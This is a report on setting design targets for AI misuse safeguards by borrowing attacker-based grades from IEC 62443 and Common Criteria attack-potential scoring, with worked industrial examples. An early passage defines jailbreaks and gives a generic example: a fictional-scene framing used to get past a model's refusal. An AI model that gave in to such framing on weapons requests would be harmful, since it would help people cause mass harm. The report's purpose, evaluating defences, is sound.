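# Grading AI misuse safeguards by attacker capability with IEC 62443 security levels and Common Criteria attack potential

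## Why security standards rate protection against classes of attacker

Misuse safeguards are measures AI companies take to try to keep users from making weapons or breaking into computer systems with general-purpose models. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as questions about how to make a nerve agent. They also use classifiers (smaller programs that screen what users type and what the model produces), identity checks, and account bans for people who break the rules.

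The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts misuse safeguards into three types. System safeguards keep an attacker who has access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep attackers from reaching the model, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two types effective over time. The scheme does not cover protection against theft of the model itself.

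A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, after the model refuses a direct question, a user might ask for a scene from a novel in which a chemist explains the procedure to an apprentice. If the model answers, the jailbreak has worked. A jailbreak is universal if one method works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, so the user doesn't need a new method for each question.

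Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than with the tools they already have. A home cook who owns a recipe book gains almost nothing from a chatbot that recites the same recipe, but may gain a good deal from one that looks at a photograph of a collapsed soufflé and explains what went wrong. A professional chef might gain nothing from either. Because the same answer can help some people much more than others, a claim that a safeguard is "strong" is incomplete unless the developer says whom it should stop.

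By convention, security engineers in other fields name an attacker class and then build against it. An attacker class is a group of adversaries defined by skill, resources, motivation or similar attributes. A design target specifies, before building starts, which attacker class a safeguard must withstand, how much effort it must resist and under what conditions. For example, a householder sets a design target by ordering a front door that will hold for five minutes against one burglar with hand tools.

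The AI Security Institute advises AI developers to turn a policy, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out. It also sees value in specifying the threat actors and the assumptions behind the requirement, but it gives no scale for describing those actors. Two older sets of standards, IEC 62443 and the Common Criteria, do provide scales. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems, and laboratories use the Common Criteria to evaluate the security of IT products.

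### Worn valves and intelligent opponents

Corrosion and friction wear out the valves in a chemical plant at a pace engineers can observe. If ten out of a thousand valves stick in a year, engineers can expect about ten to stick in a year among the next thousand valves of the same make in similar conditions. They can also combine such estimates. If a valve fails to close once in every hundred times it needs to, two such valves in series that fail independently will both fail about once in ten thousand times (1/100 × 1/100).

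This arithmetic fails against an intelligent attacker. Someone who has learned to jam one valve will probably use the same method on a neighbouring valve, so the failures are no longer independent. They will ignore the valves altogether if the control room door is open. A plant's average strength does little to protect it when the attacker chooses the target, and a year without incidents is weak evidence about the next one.

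In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, describes a large building with a device that cuts the electricity when current leaks. Experience suggests that the device malfunctions about once a year, and the safety analysis uses that figure. An intruder then gets in through a networked smart meter and reprograms the device so that it fails. Staff reset or replace it, and the next day the intruder does the same thing. The failure rate has gone from once a year to once a day, although the device has not aged and the earlier failures were counted correctly.

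Ladkin also traces the stages by which a software flaw comes to cause harm. At first nobody knows of the flaw. Then someone learns that it exists, and later which state of the system would be dangerous, but not how to bring that state about. Up to this point, the chance of harm is the frequency with which the system enters that state in ordinary operation. The chance becomes enormously higher once an exploit exists, meaning a working method for triggering the flaw. At the final stage, somebody has already inserted the exploit into the system. From then on, the chance of harm depends on whether a person with a motive and access uses it, which Ladkin considers a social matter and not a proper subject for an engineering probability. The owner of an exploit can also sell it or give it away, however hard it was to develop. A jailbreak posted on a public forum changes an AI developer's position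 in much the same way, overnight and with no change to the model.

A security protocol can be proved correct and still be broken. In 2017 the KRACK attack broke WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, although researchers had proved that its method for agreeing on keys was correct. In *Spannungsfeld Safety und Security*, Braband (2018), a railway-safety engineer at Siemens, notes that the proof was right but the hackers had not kept to its assumptions. For him, safety deals with unintended events and security with intended ones, and in security the situation can change at very short notice even for an operator who has followed every standard. Safety software would therefore ideally never change, whereas security software needs almost constant updates (Braband and Schäbe, 2021, *Safety vs. Security*).

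Probability can also express a degree of belief rather than a counted frequency, and some risk analysts model attackers this way, using game theory. In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, Braband (2017) objects on practical grounds that a safety authority has to accept the assessment, and subjective probabilities are hard to defend in an approval process when lives are at stake. He also cites guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, which keeps the word "likelihood" for hostile acts but has assessors derive it from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, so they still end up describing an attacker.

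### Safety integrity levels and security levels

Functional safety is the field that works with failure rates. It concerns systems that must act correctly to keep people from harm, such as the emergency shutdown of a boiler. Its general standard is IEC 61508. In the definitions reproduced by VTT, the Finnish research centre, safety integrity is the probability that a safety-related system satisfactorily performs its specified functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period. A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four ranges of this probability. An engineer who knows the SIL of a shutdown function therefore knows roughly how often it may fail.

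In functional safety, numerical failure rates apply only to random failures, such as a worn component, as Ladkin (2019) explains in *IEC TR 63069*, a post to a system safety mailing list. For design faults, which recur in every copy of the design, IEC 61508 provides tables of development methods and sets no failure rate for the software to meet. A security vulnerability is also a design fault, so security is closer to the part of functional safety that already works without failure rates.

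The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) explains that the security levels in IEC 62443 match the required countermeasures to the strength of a potential adversary. The levels range from protection against casual or accidental violation at level 1 to protection against well-resourced, highly motivated attackers at level 4.

Both scales have four steps, and Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, suspects that the security scale has four because most safety standards do. This resemblance encourages people to match the two scales. The online manual for PLCnext, a platform for industrial controllers, says that the security level "could be compared" to the SIL, then describes the differences. Ladkin (2016), in *Rethinking Safety and Security/11 PCB Layout Myths*, calls equating the levels of different standards a common mistake. His example is from within safety engineering,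 where the levels used in avionics express how critical an item is to the aircraft, whereas a SIL is a reliability requirement on one function.

Braband finds "no simple match" between the security level and the SIL. The two overlap only at security level 1, which assumes no determined attacker and covers the operator error and foreseeable misuse that safety engineers have to deal with anyway. Railway safety standards directly cover more than half of the level's 41 system requirements, and good practice in railway safety systems usually satisfies about another quarter. The rest mostly concern keeping the system available under attack and tracing who did what.

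The clearest attempt to merge them came in a draft of IEC 62443-3-2, the part of the series on risk assessment. Its example procedure scored the likelihood *L* and the impact *I* of a threat from 1 to 5 each, multiplied them to obtain a risk *R*, and divided by 4, which the drafters had set as the tolerable risk. The target security level followed from

SL-T = min{4, ⌊*R*/4 − 1/4⌋}

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. A likelihood of 4 and an impact of 4 give *R* = 16, and the formula yields level 3. Raise the impact to 5 and *R* becomes 20, which yields level 4. With *R* at 4 or below the result is zero, so that the system would need no protection even against accidents.

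Braband objects that nobody had justified the figure of 4 for tolerable risk. He also points out that the scores are only ranks, so an impact of 4 need not be twice as bad as an impact of 2, and multiplying scores has no defined meaning. Assigning real quantities to the ranks does not fix the method, since two scenarios with the same product can then differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand. His most important objection for this report is that the formula defines a security level as an amount of risk reduction, as in functional safety, while the rest of the series defines it by a type of attacker, and the drafters did not explain how to translate one into the other. He calls the result "pseudo-quantification" and thinks it dangerous because it lets users avoid thinking about security qualitatively. The draft failed its vote and the committee started again. In his 2017 paper,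 Braband adds that quantifying risk reduction for IT security, as engineers do for safety, "seems a fallacy".

Braband's criticism is strongest against this particular formula. Attacker types might still be connected with risk in some other way, and Braband keeps the risk matrix as a cross-check. He chooses the level by type of attacker, then checks whether the remaining risks look tolerable. In practice, engineers apply the two standards together. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) quotes the passage in IEC 61508 that calls for a security threat analysis once malevolent action is reasonably foreseeable. Other standards cover how to conduct the analysis, as Braband notes in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity* (2015).

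### Attacker, effort and harm

People who say a system has "high" security may be describing the harm a breach would cause, the attacker the system should withstand, or the effort an attack would take. There are grades for each.

In civil aviation, engineers sort possible failures of an aircraft function into five classes by the harm they could cause, from catastrophic to "no safety effect". The class determines how rigorously they must develop the function, from level A down to level E (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012, *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*). Some security levels are also based on harm. The levels in the draft European standard prEN 50742, as *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) presents them, depend on the possible consequences if someone corrupts a safety function. The lowest level requires no specific measures because the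 system is isolated or its corruption would not endanger anyone.

IEC 62443 grades protection by the attacker it is meant to stop, and a grade holds only for that attacker. Braband illustrates this with cockpit doors. Crews mostly left them unlocked until September 2001. Airlines then had them locked from the inside against hijackers, and later fitted electronic locks that a pilot could override for some minutes at a time. In March 2015, a pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, alone in the cockpit, is believed to have locked himself in and crashed the aircraft. The lock that protected the cockpit from passengers helped an attacker who was already inside.

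The Common Criteria grade attacks by the effort they require, using a points score called attack potential that is based on factors such as time, expertise and equipment. When Blanquart and colleagues tried to apply the method to aerospace software, a testing laboratory advised them against the top grade of vulnerability analysis. That grade assumes heavy equipment and long study, which made much more sense for smartcards held by hostile owners than for the embedded software they had in mind.

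Grading by attacker is easy to confuse with grading by effort, because stronger attackers can usually put in more effort, but the two grades are established differently. Testers can attack a product and record the effort it took, but they cannot tell from that record whether anyone will want to make that effort. Blanquart and colleagues accordingly warn that the final effect on a system still depends on how likely attacks are and of what kind. For grading by attacker, Braband, describing a German guideline for railway signalling, insists that assessors evaluate a realistic type of attacker and not the resources that a successful attack would need. The railway operator and the safety authority then decide which attackers the system must withstand. Testing the product cannot settle that decision, because it is a judgement about the world outside the system.

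Grades of this kind could set design targets for AI safeguards, as they already do in industrial security. There, a level expresses the target that a group of assets is designed to meet, although *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) cautions that the level does not by itself determine which rule an engineer should implement. Before release, an AI developer might commit to safeguards that hold against a novice who has a month to spend on bypassing them, and outside testers could check the claim.

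It is also unclear whether the classes fit people who seek weapons. They can be hard to apply even to industrial systems. According to *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023), the definitions do not make clear whether a given attacker belongs at level 3 or level 4. AI misuse complicates classification further because it can draw on two separate abilities, evasion skill (getting past the safeguard) and weapons skill (carrying out the harmful task). A person may have one without the other, such as a trained chemist who has never tried a jailbreak.

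## IEC 62443 security levels

The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the IEC jointly develop the IEC 62443 series, which engineers now apply to buildings and medical devices as well as factories. An asset owner operates the plant and is responsible for its security, product suppliers make the equipment, and integrators assemble it into a working system.

Part 3-3 of the series describes the attacker at each security level (SL) by their means, resources, skills and motivation. The table follows the definitions in *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide from ISAGCA, an ISA alliance that promotes the series.

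| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | intentional | simple | low | generic | low |
| SL 3 | intentional | sophisticated | moderate | specific to control systems | moderate |
| SL 4 | intentional | sophisticated | extended | specific to control systems | high |

The row for SL 1 has no attacker attributes because the level covers accidents and idle curiosity, such as a contractor who plugs in a laptop and changes a setting on the wrong pump. SL 2 and above cover deliberate attacks. SL 3 and SL 4 share the same means and skills, so an assessor can distinguish them only by judging the attacker's resources and motivation. This helps explain why *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* reported that the boundary between them is unclear.

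The attributes also rise together, so the table has no row for a well-funded amateur or for an experienced plant engineer with a grudge and no budget. These levels are unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL5, a scale for protecting AI model weights from theft.

### Zones, conduits and three kinds of level

Under part 3-2 (IEC, 2020), the owner first defines the system under consideration, then divides it into zones and conduits and assesses the risk for each. The owner next sets a target level for each zone and conduit, rather than one for the whole plant, and documents the resulting security requirements.

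A zone is a set of assets grouped by risk, function, location or a similar criterion. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connects two or more zones and has common security requirements. In a brewery, the boiler's emergency shutdown system might be one zone, the bottling line another and the office computers a third. The network link that carries production figures from the bottling line to the office would be a conduit. According to ISAGCA, part 3-2 requires or recommends that owners separate business computers from control equipment, and that they also separate safety-related assets, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through external networks.

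The division limits how far an intruder can get, so breaking into the office email does not in itself give access to the boiler. It also saves money, because the owner can protect the shutdown system heavily without buying the same protection for the bottling line.

Before dividing the system, the owner makes a first, rough assessment of risk. This draws on the company's guidelines for tolerable risk and on the hazard analyses that engineers have already made for safety purposes. If the initial risk exceeds what the company tolerates, a detailed assessment follows. At the end, the owner has three kinds of level to work with:

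- The target level (SL-T) is the level the owner wants for a zone or conduit. It comes out of the risk assessment.
- The capability level (SL-C) is the level a product can provide by itself when the integrator has installed and configured it properly.
- The achieved level (SL-A) is the actual level of the installed system.

The owner uses SL-T to choose products by their SL-C. After installation, the owner checks that SL-A meets or exceeds SL-T, according to Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*.

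A product whose SL-C is too low may still be usable in the zone. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, and an old controller may be unable to check passwords. The owner can then add a compensating countermeasure, which is a substitute outside the product for a function it lacks. For example, the old controller could be kept in a locked cabinet and reached only through a newer device that checks the identity of everyone who connects. IEC (2013), in the introduction to part 3-3, explicitly allows a zone to reach its target without every component supporting every requirement at that level. The owner should document the substitutes so that SL-A reflects what the design provides.

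### Why a level has seven numbers

Requirements in the series fall under seven headings, called foundational requirements (FR):

| | Foundational requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FR 1 | Identification and authentication control | Establishing who or what is connecting, whether a person, a program or a device |
| FR 2 | Use control | Holding users to the actions they have permission for, and monitoring them |
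| FR 3 | System integrity | Preventing unauthorised changes |
| FR 4 | Data confidentiality | Keeping stored and transmitted data from people who should not see it |
| FR 5 | Restricted data flow | Dividing networks and limiting unnecessary traffic between them |
| FR 6 | Timely response to events | Reporting violations, keeping evidence and correcting the problem |
| FR 7 | Resource availability | Keeping essential functions running under attack |

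Each heading gets its own level, so the security level of a zone is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The idea goes back to *Security Assurance Levels* (2010), by Gilsinn and Schierholz, researchers at NIST and the engineering company ABB. They compared security with functional safety, where a safety integrity level expresses protection as one number. They argued that a single number is much harder to justify for security, because security systems have broader uses, more kinds of consequence and more possible chains of events leading to harm.

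One of IEC's examples is the vector (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3). It might suit a zone that needs strong control over who connects and what they change, but holds little confidential data, so FR 4 can stay at 1. Any single number loses this information. Using the highest element, 3, would wrongly imply that the zone's data are well protected against eavesdropping, while using the lowest, 1, would imply that the zone has no defence against deliberate attack. The average, about 2.3, matches no attacker in the table. Averaging also treats the levels as quantities when they are only ranks, the same mistake Braband found in the draft formula for SL-T.

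### One login at four levels

Each foundational requirement contains several system requirements (SR), and many of these have requirement enhancements that apply only from a certain level upwards. The first of them, SR 1.1, concerns the identification of human users. *IEC 62443 3-3*, a paraphrase of the standard in the research data repository of TU Wien, gives its four steps:

1. At SL 1, the control system identifies and authenticates human users. A group such as the control room operators can do this by role, so that a whole shift might log in as "operator".
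2. At SL 2, the system also identifies each person individually.
3. At SL 3, it also demands multifactor authentication, for example a password and a code from a token, from anyone who connects through an untrusted network.
4. At SL 4, it demands multifactor authentication on every network, including those inside the plant.

Each step removes something an intruder could use. With individual accounts, the owner can delete a dismissed employee's account without changing everyone's password, and can see whose account changed a setting. The token makes a stolen password useless to someone connecting from the internet and, at SL 4, to an intruder inside the building.

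The corresponding requirement for single components, in part 4-2, has fewer steps. *IEC 62443 4-2*, another paraphrase in the same repository, lists multifactor authentication on all of a component's interfaces from SL 3 and nothing further at SL 4. A product built to resist an attacker with moderate resources therefore has to meet the same authentication requirement as one built to resist an attacker with extended resources.

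Part 4-2 as a whole shows the same pattern. ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024), a paper from the main certification programme for the series, counts 50 requirements at SL 1, 93 at SL 2, 116 at SL 3 and 122 at SL 4 across all types of component. The step from SL 1, which covers accidents, to SL 2, which covers simple intentional attacks, adds 43 requirements, and the step from SL 3 to SL 4 adds six. Those six could still matter a great deal, but the counts give no reason to think the four levels are evenly spaced.

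### A zone that misses its target

Suppose a water works has a zone for dosing chlorine. It contains a controller that runs the pumps, a screen for the operators and a connection through which the supplier's technician can log in over the internet. The owner's risk assessment produces IEC's example vector as the target:

SL-T = (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3)

The integrator buys a control system whose SL-C equals or exceeds this in every element. It supports multifactor authentication, but nobody switches the function on for the technician's connection, where a password is enough. All other requirements are in place. A zone reaches a level under a heading only by fulfilling all the requirements for that level, so FR 1 drops from 3 to 2:

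SL-A = (2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3)

The zone misses its target in the first element. An owner who compared only the lowest element of each vector would get 1 for both and accept the zone, even though the missing function protects the only entry point from the internet.

The owner can fix this in several ways. The integrator can turn the function on, since the product already supports it. The technician could instead connect through a separate gateway that requires a second factor, which the owner would document as a compensating countermeasure. Removing the connection would also work, because the enhancement applies only to access through untrusted networks.

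A year later, the operators start sharing one login at the screen because it is quicker. The security level for FR 1 falls to 1, although the equipment and its certificate have not changed. The shared login may be justified, because authentication must not hinder emergency actions or critical control functions. An operator who forgets a password during a chlorine leak must still be able to stop the pumps. Where a shared login is needed, the owner can restrict access to the control room, a physical measure mentioned in the paraphrase of SR 1.1, and judge whether that makes up for the lack of individual logins.

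### What a level certifies

The guide's general definition of a security level is a "measure of confidence" that a system, zone or conduit has no vulnerabilities and works as intended. The evidence assessors gather is much narrower and shows only whether the required functions are present. According to IEC, part 3-2 uses the requirements of part 3-3 "as a checklist". The owner compiles the list for the target level, and someone then checks the design for completeness, which yields SL-A. ISAGCA says SL-A is measured later, when the system is in operation.

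For the water works login, the assessor checks whether the login requires a second factor and does not need to record how long a skilled person took to get in without one. A timed break-in test would also be difficult to set up, because the definitions give no hours or sums of money for words like "moderate" and "extended". A tester who had failed to break in after two weeks would not know whether an SL 3 attacker would have given up by then.

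Part 3-3 also does not set a quality standard for each function. IEC states that the part specifies only functional requirements, not how to meet them, so that suppliers and integrators can make their own choices. Two products can both have a listed function, such as a login with a second factor, even if a programming error in one of them lets an attacker skip the login page.

The series addresses such errors in Part 4-1, which sets requirements for how a supplier develops its products. These include threat modelling, a systematic search for ways to attack the design. Part 4-2 requires this development process at every security level, so the process does not get stricter for stronger attackers. The series grades processes on a separate scale of maturity levels, which measure how thoroughly an organisation follows its procedures.

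Certification works requirement by requirement too. The IEC leaves attesting conformity to independent certification bodies. ISASecure's *SSA-102 Baseline Errata* corrects the programme's specifications for certifying control systems, and a 2019 entry adds validation activities for six requirements and changes the stated reason for not validating another. A validation activity can be a serious technical test, but it yields a verdict on a single function, and nobody adds up the effort of an attack on the whole system.

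The planned part 1-3 would describe how to derive quantitative metrics from the requirements, but it had not appeared as of June 2025. A European evaluation method may come sooner. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment from the European standards body for electrical engineering, would add a full evaluation method to part 4-2 to bring it into line with the EU Cyber Resilience Act. The draft distinguishes between checking, where the evaluator makes a simple comparison, and examining, where the verdict depends on analysis and expertise. Both terms come from ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluation manual of the Common Criteria. An informative annex covers security test grades. The draft was still at the enquiry stage in February 2026, so its content may change.

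Until the levels include such tests, the claim that a level protects against a given type of attacker depends on the judgement of the committee that chose the required functions. The committee may have judged well, since multifactor authentication makes remote break-ins harder. But an SL 3 certificate is evidence that a product has the functions experts consider appropriate against a skilled attacker, which is weaker than evidence that a skilled attacker tried and failed to break in. An AI developer could pass a comparable check by showing that it runs classifiers and bans accounts, even if no one had tried to get past these safeguards.

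### Attackers or consequences

Critics of attacker-based levels can argue that protection should depend on the harm an attack could do, however skilled the attacker is. In the chlorine pump example, suppose someone publishes a tool that opens the dosing valves on a common type of controller, and a teenager downloads it. The teenager has generic skills, few resources and little motivation, which is the profile of the SL 2 attacker, but could still kill people by poisoning a town's water. Some schemes base protection on the possible harm, including aviation's development levels and the draft machinery standard prEN 50742.

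The example also shows a gap in the definitions. The teenager has generic skills but a sophisticated tool, so the case falls between SL 2 and SL 3. The levels are defined as if means and skills rise together, but a published exploit can give sophisticated means to an attacker with only generic skills.

Defenders of the series reply that the owner accounts for consequences when setting SL-T. ISA's white paper on part 3-2 describes an assessor who identifies vulnerabilities, threats and the consequences of a successful attack, ranks the risks, and chooses measures to reduce them to a tolerable level. The guide's list of consequences starts with danger to the safety or health of the public and employees. A chlorine zone should therefore get a higher SL-T than a zone that prints labels, even if the same teenager threatens both. On this account, the four levels define the available protections,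 and the owner uses the risk assessment to choose the level each zone needs.

The reply is correct about the procedure and answers the claim that the series ignores consequences, but deriving a level from those consequences remains difficult. Part 3-2 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe the method, and its risk matrices are only examples. Two owners with identical chlorine zones can follow the standard and arrive at different targets. There is no agreed rule for when a possible death calls for protection against an attacker with "moderate resources", and the committee's attempt at a formula failed its vote.

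An owner who tries to judge the attacker directly has little evidence to work with either. Dale Peterson's *Security Assurance Levels Dream or Possible Reality* (2010), written while the levels were still in development, identified two obstacles. The attacker's motivation can vary with the target, and data were lacking on threats, the likelihood of vulnerabilities and how often attackers compromise control system components. The first obstacle is built into the scheme because motivation is one of the four attributes. It depends on both the attacker and the particular plant, so a supplier who sells the same controller to a brewery and a chemical works cannot know it.

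Raising the level because of consequences also changes what it means. An SL-T of 3 could mean that the owner expects skilled intruders, or that the owner expects amateurs but fears the damage they could do. A tester needs to know which, because the two call for different tests. A higher level also may not stop an amateur. For example, multifactor authentication would defeat a tool that relies on stolen passwords, but not one that exploits an error in the controller's network software. Prompt updates matter more against the second tool, and Part 3-3 assumes that the owner already manages updates under another part of the series.

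Replacing the attacker scale with a scale of consequences would not solve this. An engineer who knows that a breach could kill a hundred people knows how much the protection matters, but not whether to defend against guessed passwords or a team that builds its own tools. It is more useful to record both the consequences and the expected attackers. The series provides a place for this in the cybersecurity requirements specification, where the owner records the results of the risk assessment, including the threat environment and the countermeasures. An owner who writes there "SL-T 3, because amateurs with published tools could cause deaths" has told the tester what to try. The objection still applies where the document contains only the number.

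### Level 2 as a minimum for products

An off-the-shelf component has an SL-C before it is installed at any site, so local threats and consequences cannot determine how much protection it should have. ISASecure argues that suppliers of these components should aim for at least SL 2, mainly because SL 1 leaves out intentional attacks, which are being detected more often on control systems.

The paper then shows what an SL 1 component may lack. It may have one shared account per role, so the records may not show which person did something. It may leave any remote sessions open indefinitely. It need not protect the physical interfaces used for factory testing, which usually remain in the finished device, where anyone who handles it between the factory and the plant could exploit them. It also need not prove its identity to the system. If it doesn't, the system has to trust whatever is connected,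 and an attacker can more easily substitute another device.

This last point limits how much an owner can repair from outside. A control system may be able to authenticate connecting devices, but only if they support a method it recognises. SL 1 requirements are also so general that two suppliers may fulfil them in incompatible or outdated ways.

ISASecure has an interest in the matter because it certifies products at these levels and its institute represents certification bodies as well as owners and suppliers. The paper describes itself as an interpretation that may not reflect the views of the ISA committee that develops the standard. Its claim that SL 2 capabilities are "necessary" also goes further than part 3-3, which lets owners use compensating countermeasures for a weak component. For a single well-run plant, an SL 1 component behind a good gateway may be enough.

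The argument for SL 2 is much stronger when it is the default. A supplier sells to thousands of sites it will never see, and some of them will have no gateway and no one who would think of adding one. A supplier that builds only for SL 1 assumes that none of these sites will face a deliberate attacker. If it builds for SL 2, it must meet up to 43 more requirements, depending on the type of component, but it makes the safer assumption that some sites will.

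## Common Criteria attack potential

In a Common Criteria evaluation, a laboratory tries to get past a login and scores the effort as attack potential, whereas an assessor working to IEC 62443 checks whether the login asks for a second factor.

The method comes from the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's (CCMB) *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022). ISO/IEC 18045:2022 has the same content. In the annex on attack potential, CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects only cross-references, so the points tables are unchanged.

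### How a laboratory evaluates a product

The target of evaluation (TOE) is the product or system that the laboratory examines. Its developer writes a security target, which describes the threats the TOE faces, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions the developer claims it has. A smartcard developer might claim that nobody can read the secret key from the chip, even while holding the card. Customers who want several suppliers to meet the same needs can write a protection profile, which sets out such claims for a type of product.

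The security target also limits which attacks the evaluation covers. If it includes the assumption that the TOE is kept in a guarded server room, the laboratory can disregard an attack that requires two weeks of unsupervised access to the opened hardware.

Evaluators read the design documents and manuals, test the functions and then look for potential vulnerabilities. They assess whether an attacker of the assumed strength could use these to defeat a claimed function, and carry out penetration tests in the role of that attacker. Tests often reveal further weaknesses, so evaluators may repeat these steps several times. A certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate.

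The Common Criteria have five grades of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A higher grade requires resistance to stronger attackers and also a harder search:

- At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses.
- AVA_VAN.2 adds an unstructured look through the evidence for common kinds of weakness.
- At AVA_VAN.3, the evaluator concentrates on parts of the design that raised concern, such as an interface so complicated that its programmers could easily have made mistakes. The public search now extends from security bulletins and mailing lists to conference papers and university theses.
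- AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 require a methodical search, in which the evaluator decides beforehand what evidence to examine and how.

Buyers more often see an evaluation assurance level (EAL), one of seven packages that combine vulnerability analysis with requirements for design, documentation and testing. EAL1 contains AVA_VAN.1, EAL2 and EAL3 contain AVA_VAN.2, EAL4 contains AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 contains AVA_VAN.4, and EAL6 and EAL7 contain AVA_VAN.5.

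### The five factors

To score an attack, the evaluator adds up points for five factors:

- Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to notice a possible weakness, develop a method and carry it out.
- Expertise is general knowledge of the product type and of ways to attack it. A layman has none in particular. A proficient person knows how the security of such products behaves, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only if separate steps need experts in different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.
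- Knowledge of the TOE concerns this particular product. Public information is available to anyone, and restricted information goes to other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information stays within specific teams at the developer, and only a few individuals hold critical information.
- Window of opportunity is the access an attacker needs. Easy access means less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product. Moderate access means less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and anything more is difficult.
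- Equipment is standard if an attacker can readily get it, for example by downloading it. Specialised equipment takes some effort to buy or build, such as tools that measure a chip's power consumption. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, very expensive or subject to controls on its distribution.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
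| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

An attack gets no points if the window of opportunity is too short to carry it out. For example, an attacker who needs two weeks to extract a key gains nothing if the owner changes the key every week.

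Time has the widest range of points. Increasing it from two weeks to six months adds 15 points, almost twice what a team of experts adds over a layman. CCMB calls the values "not mathematically proven" and expects evaluators to adjust them to the technology. Evaluators may also choose values between those listed, so an attack that uses up twenty samples can score 2 or 3 for access.

### From points to a verdict

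The total falls into one of five bands, each named after the attack potential that an attacker needs:

| Points | Attack potential required | TOE resists attackers up to | Grades the TOE fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none of the bands | all five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.5 |
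| 25 or more | beyond High | High | none |

A TOE fails if even one successful attack falls in a band it is supposed to resist. If the developer claims AVA_VAN.5 and the laboratory finds an attack worth 21 points, the TOE fails, even if it resisted every other attack. The lowest-scoring successful attack therefore decides the result, which is appropriate when an opponent can choose which weakness to attack.

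A TOE can also pass with known weaknesses, as long as exploiting them requires a higher attack potential than the claimed grade covers. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators under the Common Criteria need not test vulnerabilities that only an attacker stronger than the assumed one could exploit.

### Two worked sums

Suppose a laboratory examines an electronic safe lock. One of its experts discovers that the chip's power consumption changes slightly when a digit of the code is correct. The work takes her three weeks, nearly all of it at her own bench, but she has to spend one afternoon at the safe. She uses power analysis tools and relies on an installation manual that the manufacturer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement.

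| Factor | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | three weeks, so over two weeks and within a month | 4 |
| Expertise | expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | easy: one afternoon, fewer than ten locks | 1 |
| Equipment | specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 18 |

The attack requires Moderate attack potential. If the laboratory finds no attack that requires less potential, the lock meets AVA_VAN.3 and fails AVA_VAN.4. If the expert had needed five weeks, elapsed time would have scored 7 and the total would have been 21, enough for the lock to meet AVA_VAN.4.

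CCMB gives the example of a computer system whose users log in with a number of four to six digits. They may not repeat a digit or choose a run such as 7654. In the worst case, the user picks four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. Excluding the seven rising and seven falling runs leaves 5,026, so an attacker who tries them in turn needs 2,513 guesses on average.

The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but the count of wrong guesses resets after five minutes. A patient attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock. At 60 guesses an hour, the attack takes about 42 hours.

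The elapsed time is more than a day and less than a week, which scores 1. Easy access also scores 1. The attacker is a layman with standard equipment and public information, which all score 0, so the total is 2.

CCMB instead gets a total of 1 and says that this is below Basic, although its own table starts Basic at 0. An evaluator could reasonably reach the same total by scoring access as unlimited, which is worth 0, because nobody guards the terminals. Another could reasonably argue that 42 hours at a terminal is longer than the day that "easy" access allows and score it 4, for a total of 5. All three totals are in the lowest band, so the system fails every grade, but near a boundary such a disagreement could change the certification result.

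### Scoring an attack and describing an attacker

Evaluators assign points to a way of attacking the TOE, and very different people can reach the same total. A layman who copies an encrypted file and leaves an ordinary computer guessing the password for seven months scores 19, all for time. An expert who spends two weeks on a different product, with restricted documents, moderate access and specialised equipment, scores 2 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 19. Both attacks require Moderate attack potential, but a measure that stops the layman, such as a longer password, may do nothing against the expert.

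The factors can also substitute for one another. An attacker can save time by hiring an expert, or use someone else's tool in place of expertise. "Moderate" therefore describes an amount of effort, and may not match the particular kind of criminal a reader pictures.

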